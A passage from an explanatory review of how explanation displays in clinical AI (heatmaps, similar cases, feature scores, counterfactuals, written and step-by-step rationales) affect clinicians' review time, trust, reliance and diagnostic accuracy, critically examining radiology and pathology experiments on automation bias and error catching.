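# Explanation displays in clinical AI and their effects on review time, trust and clinical decisions

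## What explanation displays show and how their effects are measured

Clinical decision support systems are computer programs that advise a clinician about a particular patient. The advice may be a diagnosis, a risk score or a measurement taken from a scan. Many now run on machine-learning models, which derive their rules from large collections of past cases and are hard even for their developers to interpret. Radiology has the most of them. By 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration had approved 190 radiology AI programs, according to *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*, a news article from the Radiological Society of North America.

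When a clinical AI gives advice, the clinician still makes the final decision and must judge in each case whether to accept the advice. Many interfaces therefore include an explanation display, which is anything shown alongside the advice to explain why the AI gave it. Developers hope these displays will help clinicians accept good advice more readily and catch bad advice more often. A display can do the first but not the second, so conclusions about whether it helps depend heavily on how researchers measure its effect.

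### One X-ray, shown seven ways

Suppose a patient comes to an emergency department with a cough and a fever. The physician opens the chest X-ray and sees an AI system's suggested diagnosis beside it, pneumonia in the right upper lobe.

Without an explanation display, the physician sees only the model's diagnosis and perhaps a confidence figure, such as 87%, which is the model's estimate of how likely the diagnosis is to be right. The figure doesn't show which part of the image led to the diagnosis.

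A heatmap (or saliency map) lays colour over the X-ray, typically red where the image most influenced the model's output and blue where it had little influence. Here the red would sit over the right upper lung. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) points out that a heatmap shows where the important region is but not what in that region was important. A red patch over the upper lobe could mean that the model responded to the cloudy tissue of pneumonia, or to a cable lying across the patient's chest.

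A box is cruder and easier to read. In the experiment that the RSNA article describes, boxes marked areas of pneumonia. The researchers drew tight boxes when the AI's stated confidence was high (80% to 94%) and looser ones when it was low (65% to 79%), so the boxes indicated certainty as well as location.

Other physicians in the same experiment saw a similar-case display, which placed an X-ray from an earlier case with the same diagnosis beside the patient's. The earlier X-ray was a textbook example when the AI's confidence was high and a subtler one when it was low. Nicolson and colleagues used a more fine-grained version, described as "this looks like that", in which the model matches parts of the new image to parts of images from its training data. With either display, the physician has to decide whether the resemblance is real and whether it matters.

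A display can rank patient features only if the system uses more than an image. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) worked with a system that predicts whether a COVID-19 patient needs a hospital bed or can go home. Its inputs include age, breathing difficulties, white blood cell count, C-reactive protein (a blood marker of inflammation), earlier illnesses and several findings from the chest X-ray. SHAP, a widely used method based on game theory, scores each input by how far it pushed the prediction towards "Hospital" or "Home", and the display lists the inputs in order of weight. For the patient with the cough, a high C-reactive protein might top the list and push towards "Hospital", while the patient's youth might appear lower down and push towards "Home". The clinicians in the study also saw explanations written as IF-THEN rules, which state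 the conditions the patient met that led to the prediction.

A counterfactual describes a change that would have altered the advice. For example, had this patient's C-reactive protein been 20 instead of 140, the system would have advised treatment at home. Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, see value in such reasoning but doubt its use in intensive care and other urgent settings, where clinicians lack the time and attention for it. For those settings they favour heatmaps and feature scores, which are quick to read. Counterfactuals are also hard to validate, because their usefulness depends on whether the imagined change makes clinical sense. Clinicians can't use a counterfactual in which the patient is thirty years younger, even though it may be true of the model.

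The last type of display is the text rationale, a written justification such as "focal opacity in the right upper lobe, consistent with pneumonia". Large language models now usually write these. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) trained an earlier kind of model on sentences from real radiology reports, and its rationales used radiologists' typical wording for location, size, severity and uncertainty. Text rationales can therefore sound like a radiologist's report, and that tone may persuade readers as much as the content does.

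### Time, trust and reliance

Review time is the time a clinician takes to reach a decision on a case with the AI output on screen. Researchers start and stop timing at different points. Kayser and colleagues timed each case from when it appeared until the participant answered, and excluded the 5.1% of cases that took more than two minutes because they assumed the reader had been interrupted. The experiment in the RSNA article measured only how long physicians considered the AI advice. The two measures can differ because a physician may take in a display quickly but then spend longer re-examining the image. Times are also comparable only if the task stays the same. Nicolson and colleagues could not compare their AI-assisted readings with unaided ones because they had asked participants to fill in more information in the unaided round.

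Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and risk. Researchers usually measure it with questionnaires, asking people how much they agree with statements such as "I trust the algorithm". Reliance is the behaviour of letting the system's advice change one's decision. *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on people and automated machinery, gives the standard account of how the two connect, in which trust guides reliance when a system is too complex for its users to understand completely. Trust does not fully determine reliance, however. A physician with a full waiting room may follow a tool they distrust, and another may trust a tool but still check every output.

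Studies often use "trust" for different outcomes, so a reader should check what each one measured. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, a systematic review, includes a study of 13 radiologists that used confidence in how a case had been labelled as its measure of trust. The experiment in the RSNA article measured "simple trust", meaning how quickly physicians agreed or disagreed with the advice, which combines reliance with time and does not measure attitude. Nicolson and colleagues observe that many authors use "trust" for the weight of advice, a measure of how far people change their estimates. So a finding that explanations "increase trust" might mean that clinicians gave a higher rating on a form, followed the advice more often, or followed it faster.

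Users' attitudes toward a system can also fail to reflect its accuracy. Kayser and colleagues told participants that each type of display came with a different AI model, but designed all the models to be equally accurate. Participants judged the model with heatmaps to be 17% less accurate, on average, than the model with text rationales. A questionnaire alone would have made one model look more trustworthy than another that was equally accurate.

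### Decision quality, and why one accuracy figure is not enough

Decision quality is how close the clinician's final decision comes to the right answer. For a diagnosis, researchers usually report accuracy, the share of cases judged correctly. For a quantity, such as the age of a pregnancy, they report the average distance from the true value.

The "right answer" is often a human judgement too. Kayser and colleagues used the majority vote of three radiologists, who agreed with one another only moderately (pairwise kappa between 0.45 and 0.50, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Bergomi and colleagues compared predictions with what doctors had actually decided during the pandemic, so a prediction counted as wrong if it differed from the doctors' decision, even if the doctors were mistaken.

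A more serious problem is that overall accuracy combines cases where the AI is right with cases where it is wrong, and a display may affect the two in opposite directions. Suppose an AI is right in 70% of cases, the rate that Kayser and colleagues set, and a display makes clinicians 3 percentage points more accurate when the advice is correct and 7 points less accurate when it is incorrect. The overall change is 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 7 = 0. The display looks harmless when measured by overall accuracy, even though it has made clinicians less accurate when the AI is wrong and they are the last check on its errors.

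Across all cases, Kayser and colleagues found no significant difference between advice alone, advice with a heatmap, advice with a text rationale and advice with both. But when the advice was incorrect, accuracy with the text rationale alone was 6.2 points lower than with the heatmap and 7.3 points lower than with both.

The pooled figure also depends on how often the AI in the experiment is wrong. If the accuracy of the AI in the imaginary example rose to 95%, the overall effect would become a gain of 2.5 points, even though clinicians responded to the display exactly as before. Provided that clinicians go on responding in the same way, a reader can work out the likely effect for a system with any error rate from the separate figures for correct and incorrect AI advice, but not from the pooled figure alone.

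### How far the advice moves a clinician

When the decision is a number, researchers can measure reliance directly. They record the clinician's first estimate, show the AI advice, and record the final estimate. The weight of advice is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the clinician moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

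Suppose a sonographer estimates from an ultrasound image that a pregnancy is 150 days along. The AI's estimate is 170 days, and the sonographer settles on 163. The weight of advice is (163 − 150) / (170 − 150), or 0.65. A value of 0 means the clinician kept the original estimate, 0.5 means they moved halfway to the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. The value is negative if the clinician moves away from the advice and above 1 if the clinician moves past it.

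*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards outside advice on average, a weight of 0.3. In another study it cites, general practitioners estimating cancer risk with AI help gave the advice a mean weight of about 0.54. The paper adds that a weight of 0.5 would generally be rational if the advice is well meant and independent of one's own estimate.

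The same paper describes problems with this measure. The formula divides by zero if the first estimate equals the advice, and if the two are close, a trivial change produces a very large value. Nicolson and colleagues excluded cases in which the two were less than a week apart, because their model gave its estimates in two-week intervals and a first estimate that close already agreed with it. Some researchers clip values to the range from 0 to 1, which can hide how strongly people react. Others divide the absolute size of the clinician's change by the sum of that change and the absolute distance between the final estimate and the advice. In the example, this again gives 13/20. But if the sonographer had reacted against the advice and dropped to 140 days, the original formula would give −0.5, which clearly shows rejection, while the absolute version would give 10/(10 + 30), or 0.25, which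 looks like mild reliance.

Neither version uses the correct answer, so the same weight of 0.65 is a good response if the pregnancy is 168 days old and a bad one if it is 152 days old.

### When reliance is appropriate

Appropriate reliance means relying on the AI when its advice is better than one's own judgement and not when it is worse. Over-reliance is following worse advice, and under-reliance is ignoring better advice. Nicolson and colleagues apply this to numerical estimates by comparing the error of the advice with the error of the clinician's first estimate. For example, a clinician might first estimate an age of 150 days, then move to 163 after the AI advises 170. If the true age is 168, the advice was better than the first estimate, so moving to 163 is appropriate reliance and staying at 150 would have been under-reliance. If the true age is 152, the first estimate was better,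 so moving to 163 is over-reliance.

The rule is based on whether the clinician had good reason to move towards the advice, regardless of whether the move made the estimate more accurate. Suppose the true age is 158 days. The first guess is then off by 8 days and the advice by 12, so any move towards the advice counts as over-reliance. Yet the final estimate of 163 days is off by only 5. Averaging two estimates that err in opposite directions partly cancels the errors, which is the ordinary reason for asking for a second opinion, but this scoring penalises clinicians for doing so. Researchers who use the measure therefore need to report accuracy alongside it.

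Diagnoses do not come in degrees, so the clinician either accepts the advice or does not. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance. Ten used a traditional scoring method based only on the advice and the final decision. Another ten used a newer method that also includes the person's initial judgment. The table gives both scores for every combination.

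| First decision | AI advice | Final decision | Traditional scoring | Scoring that uses the first decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct reliance on AI |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect reliance on AI |
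| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted |

Traditional scoring counts the cases in the top and bottom rows as reliance, even when the advice may have played no part. A physician who diagnoses pneumonia correctly, receives the same diagnosis from the AI and keeps it is scored as relying appropriately, while one who independently makes the same mistake as the AI is scored as over-relying. The newer scoring excludes these cases and keeps the four in which the person and the AI disagreed. It requires the experimenter to ask for a decision before showing the advice, which may itself change how people treat the advice.

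Plain agreement rates are an even weaker measure. If the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, two physicians can each accept its advice 80 times with very different results for patients. One who accepts at random takes, on average, 64 correct suggestions and 16 wrong ones, while another might accept only the 80 correct ones. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes a formal way to separate how often a person follows the advice from how well the person can tell one situation from another. It computes the loss due to each by comparing the person with an ideally rational decision-maker who faces the same task.

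Explanations can raise the overall rate of appropriate reliance without measurably improving people's ability to spot errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice that draws on several types of data, written explanations raised that rate by 2.1 points under one form of advice and by 3.8 points under another. But participants overrode incorrect advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and in 37.7% with them, a difference well within the range of chance.

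Much over-reliance comes from automation bias and anchoring. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it independently. It leads to errors of omission, when a clinician misses a problem because the system failed to flag it, and errors of commission, when a clinician adopts a wrong output. Anchoring is the tendency for a figure or suggestion already seen to pull a later judgement towards it. For example, a pathologist who would have put the share of tumour cells in a sample at 20% might see an AI estimate of 40%, think it much too high and write down 30%. The AI estimate has then raised the pathologist's figure by 10 percentage points, even though the pathologist rejected it.

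Rosbach and colleagues measured automation bias and anchoring in 28 pathology experts, who estimated tumour cell percentages alone and then, at least two weeks later, with AI help. They counted automation bias whenever a correct first judgement became wrong after wrong advice, which happened in 7% of all AI-assisted estimates. That total includes the many estimates in which this error could not occur because the expert was wrong to begin with or the AI was right. If the error was possible in a quarter of the estimates, the rate among those would be 28%. For anchoring, they fitted a statistical model and found that the AI's figure influenced the final estimate nearly as much as the expert's own figure did. This influence does not by itself show a bias, since it is also sensible to lean towards advice that is often good.

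### What each kind of experiment can show

In a vignette study, researchers prepare a handful of short case descriptions, often with an image, and many clinicians judge the same ones online. *Do as AI say* is a typical example: 138 radiologists and 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine each judged eight chest X-rays, six with accurate advice and two with inaccurate advice. This design gives researchers control and many participants, but little variety in the cases. In a follow-up, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) had to discard two of their eight cases, one because the X-ray was normal and had nothing to mark, the other because of a technical fault. The results from 222 physicians were therefore based on only six X-rays, one of which was much harder than the rest.

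That follow-up also gave only correct advice. It can therefore show whether marking the finding on the image helps physicians reach the correct diagnosis when the AI is right, but not whether the marking would make a false diagnosis more convincing.

A reader study asks clinicians to work through a longer series of images, somewhat as they would in a reading session, and often uses the output of a working model. The longer series measures each reader more reliably and covers a wider range of cases, but clinicians' time is expensive and the groups can be very small. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations in medical imaging. They rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as at high risk of bias, whatever its other merits. They excluded another 90 papers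 at the last stage of screening because no health professional had evaluated the explanations.

Some studies rely on clinicians' ratings of explanations. In the study by Bergomi and colleagues, ten clinicians scored each explanation for how easy it was to understand and how much it helped them decide. These scores show what clinicians like, but their answers to a side question were more informative. On average, they agreed with the prediction 86% of the time, although the researchers had chosen the cases so that half the predictions were wrong. Even if the clinicians accepted every correct prediction, they must have accepted at least 72% of the wrong ones. The explanations may have contributed to this, but every case came with explanations, so there is no comparison to show whether they did.

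Researchers also have to decide whether each clinician sees one display or all of them. In a between-subjects comparison, different clinicians see different displays, so nobody carries over a habit from one display to the next. However, clinicians vary a great deal in skill, and the experimenter needs many of them before the differences average out. In a within-subjects comparison, each clinician sees every display, and their results are compared across displays. This takes fewer people, but practice and fatigue can affect the results. Kayser and colleagues guarded against this by shuffling the order of the four conditions for each participant and enforcing three-minute breaks. Rosbach and colleagues relied on the two-week gap for the pathologists to forget their first answers. The unaided round always came first, so some of any improvement in the second round could come from practice.

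Most experiments that examine AI errors introduce them deliberately. A good commercial system might make too few mistakes in a session of fifty images to study, so researchers select cases in which the advice is wrong or write the wrong advice themselves. Kayser and colleagues made 30% of the advice wrong, as a compromise between having enough errors to study and making the AI seem useless. Such experiments can show how clinicians respond to errors, but not how often errors will occur in a hospital. They may also overstate how well clinicians catch errors, since someone who has seen several in a short session has reason to be on guard. Rosbach and colleagues instead used the mistakes a real model made on images unlike those it was trained on, which is more realistic but gives the experimenter less control over which cases contain errors.

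### The right comparison

To find the effect of an explanation, a study has to compare AI advice that has an explanation with the same advice without one. Many studies instead compare AI support with unaided clinicians, which measures the combined effect of the advice and any explanation. If clinicians score 70% alone, 80% with AI advice and 81% with advice and a heatmap, a study that tested only the first and last conditions would report an 11-point gain for "explainable AI", even though the advice alone accounts for 10 of those points. Gaube and colleagues add that checking someone else's suggestion is a different mental task from gathering findings and working out a diagnosis from scratch, so a comparison with unaided clinicians changes the task as well as the information.

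The medical experiment in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* properly compares explained with unexplained AI advice. Two groups of radiologists, each given one kind of advice, looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on diseased and on healthy patients, was 79.1% without the explanation and 83.8% with it. Both groups detected disease at the same rate, 90.4%, which implies that the explanation helped by preventing false alarms.

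The experiment in the RSNA article, by contrast, had no group with unexplained advice. When the AI was right, physicians who saw boxes were right in 92.8% of cases, compared with 85.3% for physicians who were shown similar cases. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%. These results allow a comparison of the two displays, but they can't show whether physicians would have done better without an explanation display, either when the AI was right or when it was wrong.

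Even the right comparison does not strictly isolate the effect of explanation when the display is a box or a heatmap, because showing the physician where to look is further advice. A physician who had overlooked a shadow in the right upper lung would benefit from a box around it, whether or not the box had anything to do with how the model reached its diagnosis.

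## The view that explanations help clinicians catch AI errors

Hospitals that leave the final decision to a clinician expect the clinician to stop the AI's mistakes before they reach a patient. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane wants training to produce "physicians who are the reason the machines are safe". To do that, clinicians have to tell good advice from bad, and a diagnosis without a reason gives them little to judge it by. In a news item from LMU Klinikum (2026), Munich's university hospital, the radiologist Boj Friedrich Hoppe argues that a plausible-sounding answer is not enough and that physicians need to see which findings support a diagnosis and where it is uncertain.

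### The argument

On this view, clinicians know things about a case that the model does not, and an explanation display shows them the grounds for the AI's advice so that they can check it against what they know. The physician treating the patient with the cough may know that the patient has had a scar in the right upper lung since having tuberculosis as a child. If the red patch on the heatmap sits exactly over the scar, the model has probably mistaken old damage for a new infection, and the physician can reject the diagnosis of pneumonia. In another patient, the red patch might cover a faint new shadow that the physician had noticed but doubted, which is a reason to accept the advice. Over many patients, clinicians who check advice this way should reject more wrong advice and accept more right advice.

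The conclusion that explanations help clinicians catch AI errors depends on explanations making clinicians both more suspicious of bad advice and more trusting of good advice. A display that made them more suspicious of all advice, or more trusting of all of it, would not help them tell good advice from bad.

This view depends on three premises, and each can fail. First, clinicians must know something the AI doesn't in order to overrule it correctly, and this becomes less common as models improve. Second, the display must reflect what the model did, and researchers dispute whether displays do this, especially heatmaps. Third, the explanation must make the error recognisable. A heatmap centred on a cable does this, but one centred on the right lump in a breast doesn't show that the model wrongly classified the lump as harmless.

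Findings that the AI misses are even harder to catch. In a 2026 experiment described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a radiology news report, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI failed to flag them. Readers also looked at those images less often and for less time. A heatmap that explains the AI's marks shows nothing at a spot the AI did not mark. A written rationale could in principle help more, because it can state that a region looks normal and so prompt the reader to check it, but only if the model produces such statements and the reader acts on them.

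### Heatmaps and deliberately wrong mammogram ratings

Pesapane and colleagues at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan tested whether heatmaps help radiologists catch wrong AI advice, in a study published in *European Radiology* in 2026. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes the study in detail. Six breast radiologists each read the same 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart, first without AI, then with an AI rating, and then with both a rating and a heatmap. The heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, a common method that uses an image-recognition network's inner layers to estimate which regions of an image raised the score for the network's answer.

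The AI's ratings resembled BI-RADS categories, which radiologists use to record how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers moved 30% of the ratings by one category without telling the readers. Even a one-category change can affect care, because moving from category 3 to category 4 usually means a biopsy instead of a follow-up scan.

The experiment measured automation bias and anchoring separately. Automation bias meant that the radiologist saw a wrong AI rating before deciding anything and followed it. Anchoring meant that the radiologist first recorded a correct reading, then changed it towards the wrong rating. Each count is out of 180 readings with altered advice. With the rating alone, automation bias occurred in 65 readings (36.1%) and anchoring in 61 (33.9%). With the heatmap added, the counts fell to 32 (17.8%) and 31 (17.2%).

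This result appears to fit the error-catching view, and the comparison is appropriate because both conditions included AI advice. The size of the effect is much less certain, because the 180 readings behind each figure came from only six people at one hospital. Each person contributed about 30 readings, so one unusually trusting or sceptical reader could shift the result by several points.

The order of the conditions is a bigger worry. AuntMinnieEurope describes the three conditions as sequential and lists the heatmap reading last. It doesn't mention counterbalancing, which would have meant showing some readers the heatmaps before the plain ratings. If all six radiologists followed the same order, they had seen every mammogram twice before they saw the heatmaps, and had worked through a full set of AI ratings, nearly a third of them wrong. Radiologists who had grown warier of the AI, or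 who knew the images better, would have resisted more of the wrong ratings even without a heatmap.

The study's statistical model also gives a smaller effect than the raw counts. For automation bias, it produced an adjusted odds ratio of 0.56, meaning the odds of following a wrong rating were 44% lower with heatmaps. Applied to the starting rate of 36.1%, that ratio gives a rate of about 24%, well above the 17.8% observed. For anchoring, the adjusted ratio was 0.61, which also corresponds to a rate of about 24%. Both effects remained statistically significant, but the model implies that the rates fell by about a third, compared with about half in the raw counts.

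It is also unclear whether the radiologists caught errors by recognising that the model's reasons were bad. A heatmap shows which parts of the image influenced the model's output, but the planted errors concerned how suspicious the finding was. If the researchers altered only the rating, the heatmap still belonged to the model's original answer, and the radiologists may have noticed that a sensible heatmap did not match a wrong rating. When a model makes its own mistake, it produces both the heatmap and the rating, so the two may agree. Alternatively, the heatmap may simply have prompted the radiologists to look again at the relevant part of the breast, which would be useful but would not depend on the model's reasons.

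On mammograms with unaltered ratings, accuracy rose from 86.2% for unaided reading to 90.1% with the AI and heatmaps. Because the comparison was with unaided reading, it can't show that the heatmaps made readers more willing to accept correct advice.

The researchers acknowledge that the AI in their study made errors far more often than a deployed system would, and that half of their mammograms showed cancer, a far larger share than in screening. If a hospital's AI misrated 30 of every 1,000 mammograms and the raw rates for automation bias held, radiologists would follow about 11 of the wrong ratings without heatmaps and about 5 with them. But radiologists may be less alert when errors are that rare, which the Milan study did not test.

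An earlier mammography experiment shows that a heatmap does not guarantee that experts will notice a wrong rating. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested BI-RADS categories. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Pictures of the interface released by RSNA (2023) show a heatmap as well as the suggested category. The system was a simulation, and the experiment did not compare displays with and without heatmaps, so readers might have done even worse without them.

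### Step-by-step rationales from GPT-4

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) studied written explanations with many more participants and with errors that the model made itself. They recruited 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience and showed them all the same 20 cases from an image quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a few sentences about the patient and one or two CT or MRI images. The quiz offers multiple-choice answers, but in the study the radiologists had to type their own diagnosis.

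The advice came from a version of GPT-4 from early 2024, which newer models have long since overtaken. The researchers left its mistakes in. They assigned the radiologists at random to four groups:

- 24 worked without AI.
- 24 saw the model's "standard output", a single diagnosis with little or no explanation.
- 30 saw a differential diagnosis, a list of the five likeliest conditions with the likeliest first.
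- 23 saw a chain-of-thought explanation, in which the model sets out its reasoning step by step on the way to one diagnosis.

Spitzer and colleagues print all three outputs for one patient, a 59-year-old woman with a painful right eye that had been blind for years. Scans showed a mass in the eye socket and signs of cancer in the liver, lymph nodes and spine. She had uveal melanoma, a cancer that starts inside the eye. The standard output suggested cancer that had spread from the eye, possibly from a melanoma. The differential list put metastatic carcinoma first, and none of its five entries was melanoma. The step-by-step rationale covered the symptoms, scans and history, and ended with a diagnosis of metastatic melanoma of the eye.

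That rationale also contained a weak step, listing the surgical removal of the eye as "Pathological Confirmation" although the case description gave no laboratory result. The conclusion was still right, but a careful radiologist could notice this flaw, which is the kind that the error-catching argument expects an explanation to reveal.

The example also shows that the standard output could include some explanation. It sometimes gave a brief reason or restated the case, and it averaged 63 words, compared with 189 for the step-by-step rationales and 209 for the differential lists. So the experiment partly compares short explanations with long ones.

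Radiologists who saw step-by-step rationales had accuracy 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without AI, 7.2 points higher than the group with the standard output and 9.7 points higher than the group with differential lists. The 95% confidence interval for the gain over the standard output ran from 0.3 to 14.2 points, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no benefit to a large one. Neither the standard output nor the differential list produced a statistically significant gain over working without AI.

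### Whether the radiologists caught the errors

Higher accuracy alone doesn't show that anyone caught more errors, so Spitzer and colleagues also measured adherence, the share of answers that matched the AI's diagnosis. For differential lists, they counted a match with the first diagnosis.

| AI diagnosis | AI explanation | Standard output | Differential list | Step-by-step rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
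| Right | Right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong | Right | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

The researchers conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians judge whether to follow the model. The results support this conclusion when the comparison is with differential lists. Radiologists followed correct advice somewhat more often, and wrong advice far less often, with step-by-step rationales than with the lists.

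The step-by-step rationale's advantage on wrong advice disappears when it is compared with the standard output. When the diagnosis and the explanation were both wrong, 30.4% of answers matched the AI's diagnosis with the step-by-step rationale and 30.6% with the standard output. The model's step-by-step diagnoses were wrong in only four of the 20 cases, so the 30.4% figure comes from 92 answers and could easily be several points too high or too low. But it doesn't suggest that the longer reasoning helped clinicians catch more errors than the short output did.

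The two groups differed mainly in how they treated correct diagnoses, and they differed most when the explanation was wrong. Radiologists followed a correct diagnosis 94.0% of the time when it came with a flawed step-by-step rationale, slightly more often than when the rationale was sound. One would expect the opposite if they had judged the advice by its reasoning, although a radiologist can spot a bad step and still agree with the diagnosis for their own reasons. Still, Spitzer and colleagues note that the correctness of the explanation had limited influence on adherence and that the correctness of the diagnosis mattered more. That fits radiologists who compared the AI's answer with their own reading of the case and paid less attention to how the AI reached it.

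Radiologists who reject a wrong diagnosis also have to find the right one. In 100 cases at the step-by-step group's rates, the model would be right in 80, and the radiologists would depart from its advice in roughly 5 to 7 of those. It would be wrong in the other 20, and they would depart from its advice in about 14. To do better than the model alone, they would need to find the correct diagnosis in more of those 14 cases than they lost by rejecting correct advice. They evidently did not, because the model alone outperformed all the groups of radiologists. Catching an error helps the patient only if the clinician then reaches a better answer or at least orders another test, and an online quiz does not allow further tests.

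### Why differential lists did badly

Radiologists who saw a differential list followed its top diagnosis in 80.0% of answers when both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, and in 63.3% when only the diagnosis was wrong. This happened even though a differential list should be well suited to helping clinicians catch errors, since physicians learn to write such lists to consider alternatives and avoid settling on their first idea.

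Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list narrowed the radiologists' thinking. They cite psychological research on fault trees, branching diagrams of the ways something can go wrong. People who study one tend to overlook causes it leaves out, and a longer list can seem more complete. In the case of the woman with the painful eye, a radiologist could carefully weigh all five entries and never consider melanoma. But a reader who finds a fault in a single line of reasoning is free to consider other diagnoses.

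They also argue that the lists gave no explicit reasoning for each option, but the printed example gives reasons for or against all five conditions. Differential lists were the longest of the three outputs and contained plenty of explanation. Participants accepted wrong advice far more often with these lists than with a short answer, which is hard to reconcile with any general claim that explanations help people catch errors.

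The gap between 80% and 30% may still exaggerate the harm, because the groups saw different sets of errors and some errors are easier to accept than others. The first diagnosis on the list was wrong in seven cases, compared with four for the step-by-step rationales and five for the standard output. A hurried radiologist might well accept "metastatic carcinoma" for the woman with the painful eye because it is close to the truth, but the main analysis counted only fully correct answers as right.

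### How much the better advice explains

Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed its diagnoses as well as its explanations. It was right in 80% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 75% with the standard output, a difference of one case in 20. A radiologist who copied every diagnosis without reading the explanations would therefore have scored 5 points higher in the step-by-step group, which could account for much of the 7.2-point lead.

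To deal with this, Spitzer and colleagues repeated the comparison on cases where the diagnosis and explanation were right in all three formats or wrong in all three. Judging by the percentages they report, these were probably eight of the 20 cases. Accuracy on them was 77.6% without AI, 89.6% with the standard output, 94.0% with step-by-step rationales and 95.8% with differential lists. The step-by-step rationales no longer had a significant advantage, and accuracy was slightly higher with the lists, which had done badly overall.

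The researchers reply that this restriction removes the cases in which AI support made the most difference. That is fair, and the result is also not a refutation because scores of 94% and 96% mean that all the formats could have been wrong in only a few cases. The restricted comparison therefore covers almost only correct advice, so it can hardly show whether step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists notice wrong advice.

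The researchers answer this objection better with a regression that uses all the cases and adjusts for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were right. In that analysis, the odds of a correct answer were about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step rationales as with the standard output (P = 0.016), and about 2.8 times as high as with differential lists. At the first ratio, a radiologist who would be right 70% of the time with the standard output would be right about 79% of the time with step-by-step rationales. So the more accurate advice probably does not explain the whole lead. However, adjusting for whether the AI was right does not account for how hard a case was or how convincing the error looked, and the formats had errors on different cases. The researchers also fitted a model that allowed for differences between physicians and between cases, and report that its results agreed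 with the main ones.

Other adjustments weaken the lead of step-by-step rationales over the standard output. After the researchers adjusted for decision time and the lengths of the AI's text and the radiologist's answer, step-by-step rationales were 4.6 points better than no AI and the standard output was 2.1 points better, a gap of 2.5 points. This adjustment may go too far, because the length of the text depends largely on its format and could be part of what makes the format useful. After an adjustment for experience, IT skills and similar traits, the lead over the standard output was 7.0 points and no longer significant (P = 0.081). The paper also reports 7.0 points for a second comparison, so that figure needs some caution.

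The groups were also small for a comparison between different people. Each had only 23 or 24 radiologists, so a few especially able ones in one group could produce part of a 7-point difference by chance. The researchers acknowledge this and recommend studies in which the same physicians see several formats.

The lung-lesion experiment in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* may be better evidence that explanations improve discrimination. The benefit was fewer false alarms. The published figures imply that radiologists correctly cleared about 68% of healthy patients without the explanation and about 77% with it. If the AI had raised some of the false alarms that the explanation helped to remove, those radiologists were catching its errors. By contrast, Jabbour and colleagues, in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), found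 that heatmaps did not protect clinicians from a systematically biased model.

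## The view that explanations make all advice more persuasive, right or wrong

Heatmaps did not protect the clinicians whom Jabbour and colleagues studied, possibly because the clinicians ignored them. More worryingly, clinicians may take in explanations and become more convinced by the advice, whether it is right or wrong. On this view, an explanation is an argument for the advice, so when an AI gives the wrong diagnosis, its explanation makes clinicians more likely to accept it.

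### Why a true reason can mislead

Clinicians can reject a bad reason only if they recognise it as bad, which often takes the same knowledge as answering the question without help. Suppose the AI's explanation for the patient with the cough is "focal opacity in the right upper lobe, consistent with pneumonia". If the opacity is an old tuberculosis scar, the explanation is still true, because a scar can look like pneumonia. A physician who doesn't know about the scar has a correct observation that points to the wrong diagnosis, and reading it more carefully won't reveal the mistake.

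Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, model this argument as a change in a reader's beliefs. Suppose an AI picks one of five drugs and is right 73.4% of the time, with its mistakes spread evenly over the other four. It recommends drug B with probability 0.734 if B is right and 0.0665 (0.266/4) if another drug is right. A recommendation of B should therefore multiply the odds on B by about 11, which would move a reader from a 30% belief in B to about 83%. In the model, an explanation multiplies the odds again, by a factor that grows with how convincing it sounds. If that factor is 2, the reader ends at about 90%, even when B is the wrong drug.

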